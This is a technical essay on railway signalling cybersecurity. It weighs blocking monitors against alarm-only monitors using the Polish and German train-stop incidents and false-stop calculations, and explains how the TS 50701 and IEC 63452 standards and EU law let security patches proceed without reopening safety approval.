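### Turning an attack into a familiar fault

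When the monitor raises an alert, the controller does not carry out the command, so the points do not move or the signal stays at stop. For the interlocking, this is indistinguishable from a message lost in the network, which its safety case already covers.

Heinrich generalises the idea in the thesis into a method for any system of sensors and actuators. When a security function detects an incident, it deliberately converts the incident into a hazard that the safety engineers have already analysed, and the existing fail-safe reaction deals with it. Engineers don't have to work out a separate safe response to every possible attack.

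Ignoring an order is safe only if the current state is safe. A security function can safely ignore an order to clear a signal, but not an order to return it to stop. The Darmstadt monitor therefore checks only orders that clear a signal or move points, and lets stop orders through unchecked.

The safety case also depends on how often the monitor refuses an order. A safety case based on a controller missing an order once in several years does not show that the railway can cope with a refusal every week.

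Dropping a bad order and waiting for the next one also gives an intruder much less power to disrupt the station than closing the whole link would. If a monitor closed the link at every alert, an intruder could stop the station by inserting a single bad message.

Heinrich's thesis also proposes a monitor based on artificial neural networks. The networks learn the safety principles from normal, incident-free traffic, so engineers do not have to write them down as rules. This monitor may also intervene in the safety messages.

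A learned model could in principle pick up overlaps and shunting without anyone programming them. But normal traffic contains few examples of rare legitimate movements, such as trains running against the usual direction around engineering works. A neural network could refuse such a movement because it is unfamiliar, at a time when staff are already busy. An engineer can trace a refusal by the rule-based monitor to a particular section and reservation, but with a neural network would mostly have to rely on testing it with more traffic. Ignoring any order that triggers an alert makes a mistaken refusal safe at that signal, but does not make such refusals less frequent.

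### Trains that stopped in Poland and Germany

Stopping trains causes disruption, as two incidents illustrate. In August 2023, people with radios sent false radio-stop commands in Poland, and in June 2026 routine maintenance caused an outage in Germany.

According to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, the Polish disruption began at about 23:30 on 25 August, when over 20 trains stopped near Szczecin, and traffic resumed at around 02:00. RFE/RL's *Poland Investigates Disruptions To Train Traffic To Ukraine* reported that on 27 August police arrested two men over signals that had halted five passenger trains and a freight train in the north-east. One of the men was a serving police officer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the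 weekend.

It happened again on 29 August, when 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* gives an average delay of seven minutes. In a statement reported in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, the infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, maintained that passengers had been in no danger because the radio-stop system is separate from the equipment that controls traffic. The short delays support the operator's view, since the signalling still worked and drivers could set off again under ordinary signals.

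A failure of the radio system itself stopped every train in Germany at about 22:30 on 23 June 2026. The network has about 33,400 km of line and carries an average of 50,000 trains a day, according to ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (2026). Service resumed gradually about two hours later, and some passengers travelled through the night. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reported no evidence of a cyberattack or physical damage.

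Deutsche Bahn attributed the radio failure to the planned replacement of a network switch, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems*. The replacement triggered a software fault that should have produced an automatic fault message but did not. Without that message, the radio did not switch to its twin system or to the further fallback, the public mobile network, although both were working properly.

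Staff could have switched to the backup by hand, but they first had to rule out a cyberattack. This is a sensible precaution, because an intruder might also get into the backup. It also means that suspicion of an attack can prolong an outage even when there was none. A railway that installs monitors should expect to have to rule out an attack after every unexplained stop.

Deutsche Bahn suspended further replacements until the manufacturer fixes the fault. It now allows maintenance only between midnight and 04:00, and only on whichever of the twin systems is not in use.

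### How stopped trains start again

If the signalling is unavailable for long, the railway switches to degraded operation, in which staff move trains by verbal or written authority. Typically the signaller locates each train, checks that the line ahead is clear and the points are secure, and then gives the driver permission to pass a signal at stop. The driver repeats the permission back and proceeds slowly, ready to stop short of any obstruction.

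The interlocking no longer enforces any of this, so no comparator blocks the mistake when a signaller confuses two trains or forgets a set of points. Thron, Faily and colleagues, in *Human factors and cyber-security risks on the railway*, treat signaller error as a source of both safety and security risk.

Automation removes little of this dependence. Athar and colleagues describe the five grades of automation, from a driver working by sight to a train with no staff on board. People remain responsible for emergencies and degraded operation in all but the highest grade.

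Railway staff also need to talk to each other during degraded operation. In Germany, the system that failed was the one they use for this, so the usual fallback for a signalling fault was missing too. A security function that can block both voice calls and signalling messages could leave a railway in the same position.

### What false stops might cost

A sum with invented but plausible figures shows how false stops could outweigh the failures that SIL 4 guards against. Suppose a railway has 2,000 monitored controllers, and each monitor wrongly stops trains 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 14 months:

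2,000 × 10⁻⁴ × 8,760 hours ≈ 1,750 false stops a year

Suppose also that one stop in 1,000 leads to a wrong verbal authority, such as permission to enter an occupied section:

1,750 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.75 dangerous events a year

If the 2,000 safety functions each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁹ per hour, they cause far fewer:

2,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 ≈ 0.0175 dangerous events a year

Each monitor would cause 10⁻⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The monitors would cause 100 times as many dangerous events as the equipment they protect, even though none of them ever cleared a signal wrongly.

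The number of controllers, the rate of false stops, the share of those stops that end in a wrong authority, and the failure rate of the safety functions are all assumed inputs. If the safety functions failed at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the other end of the SIL 4 band, they would cause 0.175 events a year and the ratio would fall to ten. The table shows how the result changes with the two least certain inputs.

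| False stops per controller per hour | False stops a year | Dangerous events a year if 1 stop in 1,000 goes wrong | If 1 in 10,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 17,520 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,752 | 1.75 | 0.175 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 175 | 0.175 | 0.0175 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17.5 | 0.0175 | 0.00175 |

The one-in-1,000 figure combines the chance that a stop lasts long enough to need a verbal authority with the chance that the authority is wrong. The first chance might be lower for the Darmstadt monitor, because a signaller can often just request the route again. A stop caused by an expired key lasts until someone replaces the key.

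The two kinds of event also differ in severity. A driver moving on verbal authority is going slowly and looking for obstructions, while a driver who sees a false proceed signal may be travelling at full speed. The ratio of 100 is therefore a ratio of events, not deaths.

However, the sum assumes that false stops happen one at a time. If a railway commissions 2,000 controllers with keys that expire on the same night, they will all stop together, as the German trains did. Each signaller would have dozens of trains to deal with instead of one, and would probably make more mistakes. Staggering the expiry dates takes almost no effort and avoids this.

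If a monitor blocks valid routes every week, signallers may stop investigating and go straight to authorising trains verbally, which bypasses both the monitor and the interlocking.

### What an alarm alone gives up

A monitor that only raises an alarm causes none of these stops, but it does not protect the railway against the first harmful order. The Darmstadt team points out that one such order is enough to cause a derailment or collision, and that a skilled attacker can stay unnoticed until sending it.

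People cannot react quickly enough to make up for this. Points can move within seconds. After a false proceed signal, someone in the security centre has to read the alert and call the signaller, who then has to reach the driver. If that takes two minutes, a train at 45 mph has travelled 2.4 km. An alarm is more useful against an attacker who needs several attempts, and for finding out afterwards what happened.

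Under the assumed figures, a blocking monitor would have to prevent nearly two dangerous events a year to prevent as many as it causes. Publicly known attacks on control channels are much rarer than that, but a well-timed one could cause a far worse accident than a train moving slowly under a mistaken authority.

A railway can measure the rate of false stops, unlike the rate of attacks, by running the monitors as alarms only and recording each time they would have blocked a genuine order. If 2,000 controllers ran for 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks, without a false alarm, the true rate would probably be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. On the assumed figures, that would put the monitors' rate level with that of the safety functions. The trial would have to include difficult conditions, such as autumn leaves, engineering works and key renewal.

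A railway can also decide rule by rule whether a monitor blocks an order or only raises an alarm. There are few legitimate reasons to move points under a train, and the interlocking should already refuse to do it, so the monitor could probably block such orders early on. A rule about which routes may clear has to allow for overlaps and shunting, so it could only raise alarms until the trial shows that it does not stop legitimate trains.

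## Patching security software without reopening safety approval

Once a trial shows that a monitor's rule does not stop legitimate trains, the railway can let the rule block orders instead of only raising alarms. A railway will make hundreds of small changes like this to its security software over the life of its signalling, and each time somebody has to decide whether the safety approval still holds.

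### Six months with a known flaw

Some rail products last up to 50 years, according to *Practical guidance on the implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from CER, the association of European railway companies. A working interlocking can stay untouched for most of that time, but security software needs patching because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in it, and a flaw becomes more dangerous once its details are public.

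Changing approved signalling is deliberately slow. Ricardo's *Safety Management* explains that a change to a signalling component falls under EN 50129, which requires a safety case and an independent assessor. The railway must also apply the common safety method, the EU's procedure for assessing changes.

Suppose again that the safety authority takes four months to approve a change and that a security fix comes out every two months. The supplier can bundle the fixes and submit a new bundle whenever the authority approves the last one. A fix then waits about two months for the next bundle and another four for approval, so each flaw stays open for about six months after its fix comes out. At any moment the controllers have about three publicly known flaws. Over 30 years the authority would have to approve 90 bundles.

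Skipping the checks would be no better. The radio failure that stopped every train in Germany in June 2026 began with planned maintenance, and a faulty update to 1,000 gateways could do the same. Suppliers want a quicker route for security changes. In a presentation for UNIFE, the European rail suppliers' association, Garcia said that "Patch management allowance is needed".

### A second case beside the first

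One aim of the second edition of CENELEC's technical specification CLC/TS 50701, *Railway applications* (August 2023), is to separate safety approval from cybersecurity acceptance as much as possible, because the two have different life cycles. The railway keeps a cybersecurity case beside the safety case. Schlehuber (2023) explains in *Hands-On CLC/TS 50701* that the safety case refers to the cybersecurity report, and engineers can update the cybersecurity case without changing the safety case. Schlehuber led the expert group behind the specification and had earlier worked on DB's security boxes, which use the same separation in hardware.

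The specification defines a cybersecurity case as a documented demonstration that a system meets its security requirements and that suitable processes and organisation are in place. The processes matter for patching because a system that was secure at handover will not stay secure unless somebody is responsible for watching for flaws and installing fixes.

IEC 63452, the international standard that will build on TS 50701, spells out the contents. EU-Rail's *Regulatory Compliance* (2026) quotes them from a draft of January 2025:

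- The cybersecurity requirements, with a description of the system, its zones, the expected attackers and the tolerable risk.
- Evidence that the system meets those requirements and is fit for operation, such as test reports.
- Information for operating the system securely, including the conditions its users must follow.
- An account of how engineers evaluated the cybersecurity risks to safety-related functions, and how the system protects against them.

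The last item closely matches a requirement for safety cases in the 2018 edition of EN 50129, so a safety case can meet that requirement by referring to the cybersecurity case. Under the draft, developers may also analyse their own source code, but an independent department or organisation must carry out any penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

A system rarely meets all its requirements on its own. If the risk assessment relies on an assumption that the system cannot fulfil itself, the supplier passes the assumption on as a security-related application condition, which is equivalent to an application condition in a safety case. For example, the supplier of a gateway may assume that the railway keeps the trackside cabinet locked and sends someone when the door alarm sounds. Under the draft, the railway's operating rules must cover every such condition, and the railway must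 check that staff follow the rules.

A cybersecurity case contains many requirements, but according to Schlehuber usually only a few high-level ones concern safety. One might be that an object controller accepts orders only from its own interlocking. The case can deal with such a requirement in three ways:

- It shows that the system meets the requirement, for instance with test results for the encryption between two gateways.
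- It shows that the system meets the requirement under an assumption, and exports the assumption. The unencrypted cable between gateway and controller is secure only if the cabinet stays locked.
- It shows that the system meets the requirement in part, and defines a compensating measure. TS 50701 gives the example of a vendor whose industrial controller lacks the access control a customer needs, and who sells it with a firewall in front.

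Under the draft of IEC 63452, the system integrator, the company that assembles the signalling, writes a cybersecurity case for what it delivers, and the railway approves it. The railway also keeps its own case, which refers to the integrators' cases and adds evidence that the railway follows their conditions. The railway must have this second case before service begins and must check it periodically. Under this arrangement, the railway can accept a new security version without waiting for the safety authority.

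### One urgent patch

Suppose a railway has 1,000 object controllers, each with a gateway on each of its two channels. The manufacturer reports a flaw in the gateways' remote maintenance software that could let an intruder take control of a gateway. The links use an unkeyed safety code, so the safety case relies on the gateways to block forged orders.

The security team first checks which devices run the affected version, whether anyone outside could reach the maintenance connection, and which requirements depend on it. EU-Rail requires railways to assess how critical a vulnerability is for their own operations, since a general severity score does not take account of what a device controls. This flaw affects the requirement about forged orders, so the safety team needs to know on the same day. Staff who think of the patch as the threat to the approval may overlook that part of the safety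 argument is already in doubt before anyone has altered any equipment.

The security centre next adds a temporary filter rule that makes the gateways refuse all remote maintenance connections, and technicians visit the cabinets in person until the patch is ready. DB's process lets operators change the rules in the central gateway and the security boxes to hold off an attack until they can install a patch. The rule must not affect signalling messages, so the team tries it on a few links first. If the flaw had been in the code that handles signalling messages, a rule blocking those messages would have stopped the trains.

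Meanwhile, a laboratory team checks that the patch carries the manufacturer's valid signature and scans it for malware. The team then installs it on a copy of the signalling network, as DB does in a simulated environment. Finally, it tests whether the flaw is gone and whether the gateway still rejects unencrypted traffic.

The other tests check that the safety case still holds. Suppose the safety authority approved the controller on condition that each encryption or decryption takes at most 25 ms. The old version took 20 ms and the patched one takes 23 ms. With four such operations in each round trip, the maximum age of an order reaching the controller rises from 780 ms to 792 ms, which is still under the 1,000 ms limit. The gateway also stays within its own limit. The team also has to time the slowest case, such as a key renewal or a restart.

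The draft of IEC 63452 allows a railway to leave out steps such as a formal handover plan when a change is minor, for example when a modified component keeps the same functions, interfaces and security capabilities. The railway remains accountable for that decision.

Deployment has to balance two risks. A bad update installed everywhere at once could stop the whole railway, but a slow installation leaves the flaw open. TS 50701 illustrates this trade-off with diagrams of vulnerability and outage time, with and without observation phases. The railway could proceed like this:

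| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 5 |
| First ten gateways, then observation | 7 |
| The rest of the first channel, about 100 gateways a night | 10 |
| Observation | 7 |
| Second channel, 100 gateways a night | 10 |
| Total | 39 |

Updating one channel at a time keeps every link working even if the new version fails. But unless the controller compares the copies of an order from its two channels, an intruder can forge an order through a single unpatched gateway, so a link stays exposed to this flaw until both its gateways are patched. Four months of safety approval before installation would extend the 39 days to about 160.

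Finally, the team records the new version number, the test results and the reviewed risk assessment in the cybersecurity case. The safety case can stay as it is if it refers to the gateway's limits and conditions. If it named a software version, every patch would make it out of date.

### What would reopen the safety case

| Event | Cybersecurity case | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The patch closes the flaw and meets every limit | New version | No change |
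| The patch slows each operation to 35 ms | New version | Reopens, because the approval included the 25 ms limit |
| The fix requires a change to the controller's own software | New version | Reopens, because that software is safety-related |
| The supplier adds a condition, such as a ban on one type of maintenance laptop | New version with the condition | No change, if staff can follow it and it does not conflict with a safety rule |
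| Nobody has a fix, and no filter rule closes the flaw | Records that the system no longer meets a requirement | Reopens, because the defence against forged orders has lost its evidence |
| The supplier stops issuing security updates | Records the date | Needs a review before that date |

At 35 ms per operation, an order would be at most 840 ms old, well within the 1,000 ms limit. The trains would be as safe as the original analysis required, and a safety engineer could probably show this in a page or two. But the railway cannot accept 35 ms within the cybersecurity case, because the authority approved 25 ms.

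A vulnerability with no fix is harder to handle because the equipment has not changed, and an ordinary change procedure starts when someone proposes an alteration. The railway has to choose between running trains with a weakened defence, adding protection such as guards at the cabinets, and stopping traffic. Stopping traffic for long leads to degraded operation, which has its own dangers.

### One case or two

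Speed is a strong argument for keeping the safety and security cases separate. Braband, who favours separating the two kinds of certification as far as possible, points out in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that a newly discovered vulnerability can change a security risk assessment immediately. An approval process that takes months cannot keep up with such changes.

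Separate safety and security cases also make responsibilities clearer. A safety assessor does not have to judge cryptography, and each organisation names a cybersecurity manager as its single contact. Keeping the cases separate also lets a railway restrict the security details while sharing the safety case widely. NPSA warns that a record of threats and countermeasures could show an attacker which weaknesses remain, so the record needs more confidentiality than safety documents usually get.

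Even Braband's scheme does not fully separate security from safety, because it puts the security requirements that affect safety into the safety case. Braband compared the 41 requirements that IEC 62443 sets for Security Level 1 with railway safety practice. Safety standards directly cover more than half, and signalling suppliers usually meet about another quarter as good practice. The rest mostly concern availability or the ability to trace what happened.

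Bearfield, van Gulijk and colleagues (2023), in *Transformation of Cyber Security/Safety Assurance*, argue that safety and security should share a common set of design constraints from the start, rather than security being added later. Safety engineers duplicate functions so that one channel can catch another's mistakes, while security engineers divide a system into zones, and the industry has no proven good practice for satisfying both in one design. Van Gulijk (2024) describes first steps towards renewing the safety assurance of trains in this way. The argument is persuasive for the design of new equipment, which is its main concern, but it offers less help to a railway that has to patch a gateway next to a 20-year-old controller.

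The harder objection to the two-case approach is that its evidence can become outdated. If a safety case relies on an eight-year-old security test to claim that forged orders are practically impossible, the claim is only as reliable as that test. TS 50701 notes that the security level a system achieves will vary over time. NPSA asks organisations to work out how their assumptions about attackers' numbers, abilities and motives affect the demonstration that risks are tolerable.

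Under an integrated view of safety and security, a railway must revisit the safety claim whenever the evidence for it changes. Every published flaw changes that evidence, so repeating the approval each time would bring back the backlog. The railway could instead revisit the claim without repeating the approval, but this requires a link between the safety and security cases that works in both directions. The draft of IEC 63452 is stronger on one direction than the other.

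During development, the integrator must plan when its safety and security teams meet, and must give the cybersecurity case to the safety team. The requirements that EU-Rail quotes for the years of operation oblige the railway to review its risk assessment, update its cybersecurity case and manage patches, but none of them mentions the safety team. A railway could therefore follow them all while its safety case still cited a claim that its own security staff no longer believed. The quoted wording dates from January 2025, and the final standard may differ.

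One remedy is to give borrowed claims an expiry date. The safety case could accept the gateway's resistance to forgery on condition that the railway reviews it every year, and within a week of finding any serious flaw. If the railway missed a review or the gateway failed one, the claim would expire and the safety team would have to act. Patches that met the limits would still go out without safety approval.

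Such reviews need someone competent to judge them. In *Implications of Cyber Security to Safety Approval in Railway*, Okstad, Bains and colleagues (2021) write as independent safety assessors and conclude that approval must account for cyber threats changing faster than safety threats. *Cybersecurity in railway* (2023) proposes an independent cybersecurity assessor beside the safety assessor. That would bring in the missing expertise, but somebody must also check the borrowed claim. On the Cambrian line, the assessor accepted an earlier French review without establishing what it had covered, and two assessors could make the same mistake with each other's work.

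### The standard and the law in late 2026

IEC 63452 is still a draft. An international team began work on it in July 2022, and Benoliel (2023) presented a timetable with publication in July 2025. National committees voted on a draft until 17 October 2025, and the Serbian listing of the standard, *Railway applications*, shows that it was approved to go forward as a final draft on 7 November. Germany's edition, *Railway applications*, was open for public comment from June to August 2026. Publication is forecast for 15 February 2027, 19 months later than planned. Until then, TS 50701 remains the main reference in Europe.

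The draft *Railway applications* offers only guidance on how safety and cybersecurity relate. Its scope statement excludes safety requirements and any constraints on the safety case, so its publication will not settle the dispute over whether to argue safety and security in one case or two.

Engineers are already trying the draft standard on a live project, the driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros in the Dominican Republic. *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Nugent, 2026) is an interview with the head of railway services at the assurance company DNV, who is also a member of the group drafting the standard. Aldegunde expects an attack to cause far more severe disruption on a driverless line than on one with drivers. The monorail's engineers can include cybersecurity from the design stage, so the trial is a good test of the draft's design requirements but a weaker test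 of how a railway would apply them to signalling that is already decades old.

European suppliers do not have to wait for the standard. EU-Rail's *Cybersecurity specifications*, released in March 2025 and updated a year later, turn TS 50701, the draft of IEC 63452 and EU law into detailed requirements for components and railways. Two EU laws matter most for patching:

| Law | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|
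| NIS2 directive | Railways manage cyber risk, including risk from suppliers, and report serious incidents | 18 October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Manufacturers sell only products that meet its security requirements | 11 December 2027 |

NIS2 applies to organisations that provide essential or important services, and affects signalling suppliers mainly through their customers. Under the text that EU-Rail reproduces, a railway's management must approve its security measures and can be liable for failures. The railway must also consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and how securely the supplier develops its products. After a significant incident, the railway has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification,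 and a further month to send a final report. Severe operational disruption alone can make an incident significant, so an attack that only put signals to stop could count, even though the signalling failed safely and nobody was hurt.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include signalling computers. Its reporting duty is probably the most useful one for urgent patches, and it also covers products sold before December 2027. EU-Rail goes further and asks manufacturers to warn affected customers, as well as the authorities, within 24 hours. In the gateway example, that warning starts the impact check.

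From 11 December 2027, a new product needs a declaration that it conforms to the Act, and for some product categories an outside body must assess it. UNIFE's *Annex to the Expert Guidance* (2026) notes that the Act makes no allowance for projects already under way, so a supplier that signed a contract in 2024 and delivers new equipment in 2028 has to comply. Equipment already on the market before December 2027 does not have to comply unless someone substantially modifies it.

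Security support may be the hardest duty to reconcile with the long lifetimes of railway equipment. In EU-Rail's template for product documents, suppliers give the date when security updates will end. The support period should match the product's expected time in use and last at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less. For equipment that might run for 50 years, a supplier must either promise updates for decades or justify a much shorter estimate of its time in use. A railway that accepts the shorter estimate will have to plan what to do when updates end.

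Rail organisations disagree about how to explain the Act. UNIFE wrote *Expert Guidance on the Implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) with CER and the public transport association UITP. The guide states that it is not legally binding and does not represent the position of the EU institutions. EIM (2026), which represents infrastructure managers, took part in the discussions and concluded that the guide risks confusing readers by deviating from the Act. Suppliers should therefore treat the guide's interpretations as the sector's opinion.

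UNIFE expects that a security update fixing a known vulnerability will not count as a substantial modification under the Act, so the manufacturer would not have to repeat the conformity assessment. For equipment on trains, however, every change also needs a separate analysis under the EU's rules on vehicle authorisation. A supplier that patches a locomotive's train control computer may therefore need no new assessment under the Act but still have to establish whether the patch affects the locomotive's authorisation.
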